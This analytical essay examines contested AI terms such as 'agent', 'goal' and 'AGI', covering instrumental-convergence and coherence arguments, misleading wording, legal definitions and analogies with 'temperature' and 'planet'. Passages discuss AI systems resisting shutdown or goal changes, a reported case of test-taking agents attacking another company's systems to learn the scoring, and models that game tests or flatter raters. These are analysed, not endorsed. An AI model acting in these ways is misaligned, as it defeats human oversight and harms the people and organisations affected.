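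Bostrom points out another exception. Software can copy itself, so an AI may have little reason to protect any particular copy, and may care more about keeping its final goal than about surviving. Suppose a second coffee machine takes over whenever somebody switches off the first. The first machine then gains nothing by resisting, unless it values survival for its own sake. An experimenter could test whether a machine values survival this way, or only as a means of making coffee, by seeing whether it still resists when it has a backup.

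| Prediction or claim | What must be true of the system |
|---|---|
| It avoids shutdown when shutdown would ruin its task | It plans, and can predict and influence the shutdown |
| It gathers money or computing power for its task | It plans, and nothing in its objective makes this too costly |
| It stops people from changing its final goal | It plans far enough ahead to predict what it would do with a different goal |
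| It avoids shutdown even when another system would finish the task | Its final goals include its own survival |
| Shutting it down would wrong it | It has interests of its own, perhaps including feelings |

Only the last two rows need anything like Bruiger's notion of an agent, and the argument for danger doesn't use those rows. The usual vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Omohundro calls the instrumental goals "drives" and says that the chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath" (Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*). Bostrom dislikes "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses* makes a similar complaint about "agent", which can have its technical sense from reinforcement learning in one account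 of AI risk and a sense from biology or the philosophy of mind in another.

### From consistent choices to a fixed goal

The coffee machine had an objective from the start. *Coherence arguments* are supposed to show that an advanced AI would come to have one, or at least to behave as if it did. They start from the claim that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. In his talk, Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she has a ticket to Chicago, she'll pay a dollar to exchange it for one to New York, another dollar to exchange that for one to Memphis, and a third to get back to Chicago, which leaves her with the same ticket and three dollars less.

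Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, explains the general idea. Anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a *dominated* strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them if this isn't too expensive. He also expects it to protect its utility function from changes, much as Häggström's paperclip maximiser keeps its goal. The argument as a whole runs:

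1. A system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing.
2. An advanced AI will avoid such losses.
3. So an advanced AI will choose as if it were maximising a utility function.
4. A system that maximises a utility function pursues a fixed goal.
5. So an advanced AI will pursue a fixed goal.

Shah objects to the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the example of the falling rock showed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point about a creature that just twitches on the ground. In premise 3, "maximising a utility function" means only that some function fits the choices. Premise 4 is plausible only if the phrase means steering towards particular outcomes. Premise 4 is false if the phrase keeps its meaning from premise 3, but premises 1 and 2 don't establish premise 3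 if the phrase means steering towards particular outcomes throughout.

Someone who appears to waste money may still be acting consistently. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted to see Paris.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection. Grace best explains what that connection might be. She agrees that consistency does not logically rule out any behaviour. But consistency may still make some behaviour more likely, and to see how, we have to consider what happens inside the system.

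A system's behavior may fit some strange utility function even though its preferences conflict. Similarly, two parked cars may look the same from outside when the couple in one are chatting quietly and the couple in the other are arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off when the argument ends.

Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for evening-only use. The user now pays 6 dollars a week instead of 5 and can't go to the morning classes. The program may just prefer to accept offers. But if it prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standard. The program may then have a reason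 to correct itself, its developers may correct it, or a less wasteful competitor may replace it.

Grace thinks the corrected program will probably resemble the old one with fewer conflicts. If it used to value a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to end up valuing it at twelve than to start valuing something unrelated, such as twitching. Because it no longer undoes its own work, it will usually pursue its aims more effectively. So pressure to be consistent probably also pushes programs towards goal-directed behaviour.

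This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah's objection makes coherence irrelevant, but Grace says she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and observes that it hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not affect a system that has nothing like preferences. Bostrom doubts that there is a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, at least from an agent's beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit slight inconsistencies in its beliefs loses little by leaving them, and saves effort.

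The claim that an AI's goals will be "fixed" also needs more support. A booking agent might serve one traveller in the morning and another in the afternoon, and be consistent in each job. It would have a reason to keep the morning's goal only if it cared about results that its afternoon's work could affect. The coherence arguments still support a weaker claim, that if an AI already prefers some outcomes to others, pressure to avoid waste makes it more likely to pursue them consistently. But they assume, rather than show, that developers will build AI systems that care about outcomes in this way.

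### Do machines need real goals to be dangerous?

A sceptic may think all these arguments fail because machines don't really have goals:

1. A machine has no goals of its own.
2. A system without goals cannot work against people.
3. So a machine cannot work against people, unless somebody tells it to.

Bruiger comes close to this when he says that a machine would not protect itself unless somebody told it to.

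No single sense of "goal" makes both premises true. Premise 1 is plausible if goals are purposes that matter to the machine. But premise 2 is then false, because a homing torpedo will turn to follow a ship that tries to escape, even though success doesn't matter to the torpedo. Premise 2 is more plausible if having a goal only means steering towards a result, since a system that steers towards nothing can't steer towards something harmful. But the torpedo has a goal in that sense, so premise 1 is false.

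Systems also do things that nobody asked for, so it would not be enough for the sceptic to reply that a navy told the torpedo what to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, found that AI agents taking a test had attacked another company's systems, knowing this was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed to do it mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but this motive is less certain than the attack itself, because the investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the records.

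A sceptic who objects to "motivated" can say instead that the agents selected actions that would reveal how the scoring worked. That wording removes any suggestion of feeling, but the attack is just as harmful. Bostrom never claimed that a dangerous AI must have goals in a richer sense. As Müller and Cannon note, he considered it irrelevant to his concerns whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", the kind of meaning that the philosopher John Searle thought no computer could have merely by running a program.

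The sceptic is still right about some things. If a machine doesn't value its own existence, we have no reason to expect it to resist a shutdown that doesn't affect its task. The lack of real goals may also matter when we decide whom to blame, since it is hard to blame something that doesn't care about anything. And calling an AI "motivated" doesn't imply that it hates people or longs for power.

A sceptic would do better to dispute the premises about planning. This is easy for a thermostat, which has no plans to compare. For a booking agent with a web browser and a payment card, the sceptic would have to show that it doesn't choose actions by their expected results, that it can't predict when people will interfere, or that it can't use its tools to stop them. The developers could test each claim without deciding whether the agent has real goals.

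## What happens when the public, the law and contracts rely on these words?

Researchers can usually look up what a colleague means by "agent", but most other people meet the word in an advertisement, a headline or a contract, without a definition beside it. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) accuse AI researchers and companies of benefiting from this. They argue that a speaker can use a familiar word to suggest a rich meaning, then retreat to a narrow technical one if somebody objects.

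Suppose a company advertises its booking program as "an agent that understands what you want". A traveller buys it, expecting it to work like an experienced human travel agent, and it books him a flight with a nine-hour stopover. When he complains, the company explains that "agent" means a language model in a loop with tools, and that "understands" refers to the model's score on a language test. Both definitions are in common use, but he probably would not have bought the program if the advertisement had included them.

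### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

LaCroix and colleagues call the ordinary flexibility of words *innocent* polysemy. They call polysemy *strategic* when a speaker conveys different meanings to different audiences, or several meanings to one audience while still being able to deny one of them. Strategic polysemy can also be harmless, as in puns.

They call the harmful kind in AI *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight". It means using terms that have been technically redefined, or that have several meanings, to evoke a familiar meaning while still being able to deny it. One of their examples is "alignment". The public hears a promise of moral harmony between machines and people, while the developers may only have trained a model on a narrow stand-in for human values, such as people's ratings of its answers. Another is "reasoning". A well-known paper on *chain-of-thought* prompting,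 in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, left open whether the model was really reasoning, but was titled "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

The accusation is less clear about intention. LaCroix and colleagues first say that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker intends to convey distinct senses. They later say that "strategic" refers to foreseeable effects and institutional incentives, so even a sincere speaker can glosslight. The second version is easier to prove but less damning. If an engineer writes "agent" in a manual because her textbook does, customers might predictably misread it. She could have chosen a better word, but it seems harsh to call this manipulation, as the paper does.

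LaCroix and colleagues trace "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false statements, to several separate beginnings. In 1982, a researcher used it for complete misreadings that a text-processing program produced without any sign of error. Researchers working on images used it in 1985 and 1999 for invented detail that was sometimes useful. These researchers had little public excitement to exploit, so the word's origin also gives little support to the accusation that it is a marketing strategy, though companies may benefit from the word now.

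### McDermott's test for program names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he coined the term *wishful mnemonics* for names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" that programmers gave to parts of their programs. He suggested that programmers give such a part a meaningless label, such as G0034, and see whether they could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

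*Truly Part of You* describes one of Drew McDermott's examples. A program stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. Neither node contains anything except its name. If the programmer renames the second node G1073, the stored statement becomes "happiness is a G1073", which is much less impressive.

McDermott thought programmers were the most likely to be misled, while LaCroix and colleagues worry more about the public. According to Paine's (2009) summary, which has the same title as McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott blamed hacker culture and the need to explore strange ideas for a loss of self-discipline in AI.

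*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* applies Drew McDermott's complaint about wishful names to benchmarks that researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. Good scores on such tests led to headlines like "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". If the test had had a neutral name, such as Test 14, readers would have wanted to know what was in it.

But meaningless names can hide connections between fields. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally begin with everyday words and then sharpen them. Reinforcement learning researchers took ideas such as reward from psychologists who studied behaviour. Their algorithms later helped neuroscientists explain dopamine neurons, which seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The shared vocabulary helped researchers in each field learn from the other, and the connection would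 have been harder to notice if computer scientists had called the quantity G0034.

LaCroix and colleagues reply that until the 1990s mostly experts used this vocabulary, and they knew its limits. Now customers, journalists and lawmakers use it too. LaCroix and colleagues therefore think a footnote disclaiming the literal meaning is not enough when researchers can foresee that most people will take a word literally.

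This reply assumes that the words mislead people. LaCroix and colleagues say that anthropomorphic terms "actively" produce exaggerated expectations, but their paper is a philosophical analysis with no data of its own. A good test would randomly assign people to read descriptions of the same system in different words, then compare what they believe about it.

### Experiments on wording

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot", and rated whatever it brought to mind. The choice of term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 36 per cent for tangibility, 18 per cent for competence, 14 per cent each for human-likeness and controllability, and 11 per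 cent for complexity. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as more competent than "algorithm" or "machine learning".

These large effects don't show that anybody was misled. The participants received no description of a system, so they had only the term to judge by. Someone who says that a computer is more tangible than artificial intelligence is right.

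The participants also judged how well the technology could do thirteen tasks compared with a human, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The choice of term made no significant difference to these ratings. Langer and colleagues suspect the comparison made people treat every term as meaning "not a human".

The second experiment is closer to the test that LaCroix and colleagues need, because it kept the situation the same. Its 622 participants read about a worker called Chris. In one story, a factory assigned him a machine part to check, based on how often different parts had broken down. In the other, a call centre evaluated him by analysing recordings of his calls. Depending on the reader, the decision was attributed to "an algorithm", "artificial intelligence", one of four other systems, or "a manager".

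In the call-centre story, people thought a decision by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" was fairer than one by "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe these differences as overall effects, but their regression uses the call centre as its baseline, so the figures apply to that story. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings there but the worst in the factory story. The terms had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

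The term "AI" suggested competence and human-like qualities, but people trusted a system with that name less to judge Chris. This would be surprising if companies used the term only to inspire confidence. A call centre that wanted its workers to accept the evaluations might do better with a plainer name.

Langer and colleagues also asked whether wording could explain why studies of automated decisions disagree. An earlier study by Lee found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. The new experiment found the same for "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "sophisticated statistical model" and "algorithm" significantly less than a manager. Langer and colleagues conclude that their choice of term could have decided whether they confirmed Lee's finding. But Lee also used the term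 "algorithm", and they did not confirm the finding with that term, so something besides wording, possibly just chance, must have contributed to the different results.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that two studies, by Inie and colleagues in 2024 and by Dorsch and Deroy in 2025, found that anthropomorphic or trust-related language had no overall effect on how people judged AI products. Both studies suggested that the effect may depend on the technology, the exact wording and what the researchers measure.

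So a label can change people's impressions of a system, but these experiments don't show that human-like words regularly make people overestimate it. LaCroix and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. That gives companies a reason to keep customers ignorant, but it isn't evidence that words like "agent" keep them ignorant.

### Who gets the blame?

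These words could also affect whom people hold responsible. LaCroix and colleagues worry that when people describe a system as an agent instead of a tool, its failures seem more natural and the company behind it less accountable.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people divide responsibility between an AI system and its user. In their story, the system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. They gave three versions to groups of between 52 and 56 people, who rated the system and the user from 0 to 100:

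| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Blame assigned to the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means, and fell almost no further when the AI also chose the goal. This is odd, because a user who asked for nothing seems less guilty than one who asked a machine to make money.

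Carro and Lagnado changed what the AI did in the story, but not what the story called it. Their results don't show that people were confused, because it is reasonable to blame somebody more for ordering a crime than for making an innocent request. But they do suggest that if a juror hears "agent" and assumes that the program chose the means, she may blame the user less than if she had heard "program". Testing this would require two versions of the story that differ only in that word and leave open who chose the hacking.

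People held humans responsible as well as machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human carried them out, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story also included the developer, participants considered the developer an important cause and the user a less important one, but rated the AI about the same as before.

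*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found a small effect in the other direction. In a study of 302 people about discrimination in bank loans, those who imagined working with an AI rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 40.8 for those who imagined working with another person. Working with an AI can therefore make people feel more responsible, but that feeling does not determine who should pay.

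### The legal definition of an AI system

Lawmakers have to define "AI system" so that companies know whether a law applies to them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, wrote an influential definition in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after people start using it. The system infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or other outputs that can influence its surroundings, and it does this for "explicit or implicit objectives".

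This definition does not define intelligence, so a court can apply it without choosing between Wang's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's. The Act's introductory text explains "autonomy" as some degree of independence from human involvement, which is the sense engineers use rather than the one philosophers use.

"Objectives" in the Act's definition can include goals that nobody chose. In 2019 the OECD wrote of "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" when it revised its definition. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition, explicit objectives are goals the developer encodes directly, while implicit ones can be deduced from a system's behaviour and may arise from its training data. The game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin would therefore have an objective in the legal sense, and a company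 can't avoid the definition by saying that its machine has no real goals. The Act also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is what its provider means people to use it for.

The word "infers" excludes more ordinary software than any other part of the definition. The Act leaves out systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a simple thermostat is not an AI system. The guidelines also exclude some programs that rely on long-established problem-solving methods. One of their examples is a chess program that searches possible moves and judges positions by a formula, without having learned from data. A chess engine trained by reinforcement learning would normally be included, as would the booking agent.

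Two chess engines could therefore play the same moves while only one was an AI system in law. This distinction makes sense as a way to regulate systems whose behaviour nobody wrote out, because these are harder to check in advance. It makes less sense as a way to identify intelligent machines, since for decades people treated chess programs as a leading example of AI. The classification has limited consequences by itself, because most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for, such as selecting job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and the courts will ultimately decide borderline cases.

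### Agents in agency law

Lawyers have used the word "agent" for much longer than computer scientists have. Desai and Riedl explain that in American common law, an agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, and another person both agree that the second will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A program that books a trip can't agree to anything, so it is not the traveller's agent in this sense.

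The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has called on society to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense" when it concerns software. Desai and Riedl think this is a mistake. Engineers and lawyers use the word in different senses, so calling the booking program an agent in the engineer's sense doesn't show that it owes the traveller a legal agent's duty of loyalty. There may still be good reasons to make companies build loyal programs.

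Agency law can still help with vague instructions, because human agents have always received them. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant uses a courier that charges $150, though two other services charge $100 and $75. The employer said nothing about price, so the question is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the employer had consented to this way of sending it. Given the urgency, the assistant probably had *implied authority* to choose the expensive courier, and the employer would have to repay the cost.

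A court could ask the same question about a human travel agent who booked the nine-hour stopover. The traveller asked for something "not too expensive", which gives the agent some freedom. But few people would take it as consent to spend a night in an airport to save five euros. The agent would have a better case if the saving were 300 euros. An agent who exceeds their authority may lose their pay or become personally liable for the deal.

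These penalties are useless against a program, which has no money and doesn't fear a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of problems to solve by other means. A developer can make a program report what it has done, and the program has less room to disobey than a human agent. The companies it deals with can also limit what it does. For example, an airline's website can reject its order.

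The law also protects people who do business with an agent. If a human agent buys goods without saying that she is acting for somebody else, the seller can hold her to the contract, because the seller could judge only her ability to pay. This rule gives agents a reason to say whom they represent. It can't have that effect on a program, so an airline dealing with one needs some other way to find out whether the traveller or the booking company will pay.

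Air Canada has tried to avoid liability by describing its chatbot as an agent. In 2022, the chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to give it to him. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the defence. As Desai and Riedl explain, calling the chatbot an agent should not have helped the airline much anyway, because agency law often binds a principal to what its agent promises.

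### AGI in a contract and superintelligence in diplomacy

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" great financial importance. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and received a licence to its technology. According to OpenAI's published account, the licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board would therefore have used a phrase from OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", to decide a question in which OpenAI had a large interest.

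In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since a narrow program could be very profitable and a highly intelligent one could lose money. It is more practical as a contract term, because accountants can measure profit more reliably than directors can measure general intelligence. The companies could still dispute what a system is "capable of" earning.

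In October 2025, the companies revised the agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. OpenAI could no longer decide the question alone, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI, and researchers who agree on every test score can disagree about the definition. The companies have reportedly since replaced the link to AGI with a fixed term. If so, the contract no longer depends on whether Brockman was right to welcome reporters to "the AGI era" when Astra came out.

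Governments can sometimes cooperate without agreeing on a word. In September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. Officials can still meet while each government uses the name it prefers at home. The difference would matter if they signed a commitment that applied only to "superintelligent" systems, because one side could claim that its own systems were merely AI.

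## Can better definitions end the disputes?

AI researchers have proposed ending disputes over words like "agent" and "AGI" by defining them more exactly, splitting each into several labelled terms, reporting measurements instead, dropping the words, or letting an organisation decide what they mean. Other sciences have had similar trouble with words, and the histories of "temperature" and "planet" give some idea of what to expect.

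### Five remedies

Chollet replaced the vague concept of intelligence with an exact one, efficiency at acquiring skills. Laboratories that accept his definition can compare their programs by the same rule, but anyone who means something else by "intelligence" can ignore his definition. Aguilera Briones says that Chollet's efficiency, DeepMind's levels and the psychometric profile are three different quantities, so a better measurement of one can't correct the others.

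Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a language with a separate word for each facet of intelligence. He compares four opinions of language models, each of which he thinks concerns a different facet:

- Performance. Researchers who tested GPT-4 thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI.
- Behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers today's models intelligent.
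- Reasoning. LeCun says AI systems are not even as smart as a cat.
- Efficiency. David Krakauer and two co-authors see little reason to expect intelligence from models that rely on an enormous number of adjustable parts.

Using separate words for ability and efficiency could reconcile Krakauer with the GPT-4 team, since a model can do many things well and still be wasteful. It would help less with the dispute between Hinton and LeCun. Hinton believes that the models understand language as people do, while LeCun denies that they understand the world, and a new word for understanding would not settle who is right. Nguyen accepts this limit, saying that conceptual rigour "does not end disagreements, but it makes them more precise".

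A third group of researchers would rather report measurements. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes scales for mental abilities with familiar reference points, as the Celsius scale uses freezing and boiling water. Such measurements could show that a program is excellent at arithmetic and poor at remembering, but readers would still have to decide which abilities matter.

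They would also need to understand the units. The research group METR rates a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An employer knows what a two-hour task is, though critics have questioned whether METR's measure is valid outside software. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index without an external unit such as time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that this lets Epoch include more benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

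Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that researchers should rely much less on the concept of an agent. They note that broad definitions might include even soap bubbles. A language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and they argue that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics. That is true, but a traveller can't tell from the arrays whether a program will buy his ticket tonight, and he might be able to tell from "it plans to wait for a sale". Gardner and Baulin still use two related terms themselves, which readers could easily confuse. They call an AI system "agentic" if it gives the impression of agency, and reserve "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things.

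An organisation that wanted to settle a definition by authority could start with Aguilera Briones's audit, which covers who wrote the definition, what they gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. He wants countries that import their AI vocabulary to be able to contest and revise it, an ability he calls "definitional sovereignty". An official definition lets a regulator act while researchers are still arguing. But making a definition official doesn't show that it draws the line in a sensible place, and two countries could adopt different definitions.

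Suppose a company has advertised its booking program as "intelligent" and now wants to be clearer. Each remedy would leave a customer with something different to dispute (the figures are invented):

| Remedy | What the company might write | What a customer could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the concept | It learns to use a new airline's website from three examples | Whether learning quickly makes it any good at booking trips |
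| Label the senses | It has performance-intelligence but little learning-intelligence | Whether it performs as well as the label suggests |
| Report a profile | It gets 96 per cent of direct flights right, and 61 per cent of trips with two changes | Which kinds of trip should count most |
| Drop the word | It searches for flights, compares them and pays | Whether it understands what he asks for |
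| Appoint a body | It meets the industry standard for intelligent booking software | Whether the people who wrote the standard also sell the software |

### How temperature became measurable

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker marked his instruments by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists solved this problem. They needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But to check that water always boils at the same temperature, they already needed a reliable thermometer.

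Fixed points also didn't settle the readings in between. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water could all show 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled. But according to NYU's notes, when the mercury showed 50, the alcohol showed 44 and the water only 26. A scientist could say that each liquid defined its own kind of temperature, that people might pick any liquid they liked, that the best liquid was the one that made the laws of heat simplest, or that only one could be right.

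Comparing instruments that worked in different ways helped. In 1837 Claude Pouillet checked an air thermometer against a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. The thermocouple put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 degrees, and six alcohol thermometers all read within half a degree of that. Air, metal and alcohol respond to heat in different ways, so the agreement was a good reason to think the instruments were measuring the same thing.

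Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. According to The HPS Podcast, investigators begin from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it. Better thermometers improved the concept of temperature, which then helped people make better thermometers, so thermometer makers did not need a finished concept.

### The vote on "planet"

When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they could not say whether it was the tenth planet. Pinder (2018) notes in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that the everyday concept of a planet had no accepted definition that could decide the question.

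In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit (IAU 2006). Pluto has not cleared its neighbourhood, so it became a "dwarf planet", leaving eight planets.

People on both sides could look up the same orbits and masses, so no new fact about Pluto decided the matter. The main definition passed by a large majority, but two votes about Pluto's class were closer. The resolution that created the class passed by 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions, and a proposal to call its members "Plutonian objects" lost by 183 to 186. More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the assembly. According to The Space Review, only members present on the day could vote, and the union's leaders kept the planet resolution secret until the assembly's third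 day.

The vote gave schoolbooks a clear answer, but it didn't bind every scientist. The union described its resolution as a definition for "IAU usage". In Astronomy (2018), planetary scientists defending their own definition, based on roundness, report at least 119 peer-reviewed papers that treat round moons as planets, some published after the vote. *Moons Are Planets (2021)* supports this definition by arguing that scientists of the Copernican Revolution had already grouped planets with their moons because of their shared geology. A geologist may want to study Pluto alongside round moons, while someone who studies orbits may want to classify them separately.

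### Which AI words are like "temperature"?

A word's meaning is more likely to settle, as that of "temperature" did, if independent ways of measuring what it refers to come to agree. Good candidates in AI are fairly narrow, such as how many examples a program needs to learn a task, or which goal best predicts its behaviour. Researchers who study goals can already compare what a model does with what they find inside it, much as Pouillet compared temperature readings based on air with readings based on metal. When Arghal and colleagues did this with a model on a grid, the two methods only partly agreed.

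"Intelligence" is closer to where temperature was before Pouillet. Most definitions rank a thermostat at or near the bottom and a healthy adult far above it, but they differ on where to place the chess engine, much as thermometers can match at 0 and 100 and give different readings in between. The evidence for *g* gives psychologists some reason to look for a single quantity in people, but Astra's uneven progress gives less reason to expect one in machines. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that AI measurement is young and often relies on ad-hoc metrics. Better measurement might show that "intelligence" covers several quantities, in which case a profile with a score for each would be the most accurate way to report it.

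"AGI", the legal term "AI system" and the vendors' sense of "agent" are more like "planet", in that two people can agree about every test result and still need someone to decide where to draw the line. Who decides matters more than it did when Pluto was reclassified, because a company may gain or lose a great deal of money when somebody rules that its product is AGI.

"Value" and "friendly" don't fit either case. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper, argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but the meaning of quality of life can't. A patient who can no longer walk, for example, may come to care about different things, and a questionnaire with fixed priorities would miss the change. An official definition of "friendly" would have the same problem, because people are still revising their ideas of what is good for them. A committee could vote on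 a definition anyway, but those who lost would think it had made a moral mistake, which is more serious than choosing an inconvenient label.

### Does a new definition change the subject?

Strawson thought that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one could not solve a philosophical problem about the everyday one. He wrote in 1963 that this would "change the subject", like offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

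Pinder shows that the objection is subtler than this remark suggests. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. The puzzle doesn't arise if they talk about temperature instead, because a thermometer will show that at least one of them has misjudged the plate, but this doesn't explain why both seemed to be right about its warmth. Similarly, a traveller may wonder how a program that discusses his plans sensibly can also seem not to understand him. A score on a language test won't explain why he is puzzled.

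Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, which is made for cutting them, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher objects that Strawson's philosopher, unlike the bacteriologist, wants to know how the pocketknife works.

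Whether a replacement helps depends on the question. Pinder thinks the astronomers could safely replace "planet" because they wanted a principled way to classify bodies and had no deep puzzle about the everyday idea. A laboratory that wants to compare how fast programs learn can adopt Chollet's definition for the same reason, but someone who wonders whether a program has a mind will learn little from it. Pinder also notes that researchers can keep the old, vague concept alongside the new, exact one. If the two have agreed in other cases, a result about the new concept is some evidence about the old one.

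In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen answers Strawson differently. He argues that people can stay on the same topic while a word changes its meaning. Suppose "family" comes to include unmarried couples. Someone who says families need more help is still talking about families, and can disagree with a person who used the word more narrowly. Cappelen thinks history connects the two uses, and that no core of meaning has to stay the same.

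Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts that this explains how people ordinarily judge what a conversation is about, but not that it answers a theorist who knows the word has changed its meaning. If one speaker says that families are a certain way and another denies it, both may be right in their own sense of the word. Cappelen replies that disagreements about what a family is affect how people live, and that a theorist who looks only at strict meanings has a specialized interest rather than a better understanding.

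On Cappelen's account, Brockman and ARC Prize could be disagreeing about AGI even if each is right by their own definition. But a shared topic doesn't help someone who relied on the old meaning. If an investor paid a company for a machine that could do any job, the company can't keep its promise by redefining "AGI" as a good office assistant.

Cappelen also doubts that anyone can control what a word means, because its meaning depends partly on its history and on billions of uses by other people. This fits the vote on "planet" and limits every remedy that needs other people's cooperation. Nguyen's separate words for intelligence would help only if people used them, and companies can keep calling their products "agents" whatever researchers decide.

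### Measures that become targets

AI developers can train a model to score well on a test without giving it the ability the test is meant to measure. Nguyen connects this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For instance, chatbots that learn to please the people who rate them may agree with users even when the users are wrong. The problem is especially serious in AI because developers use the same scores to judge their systems and to improve them.

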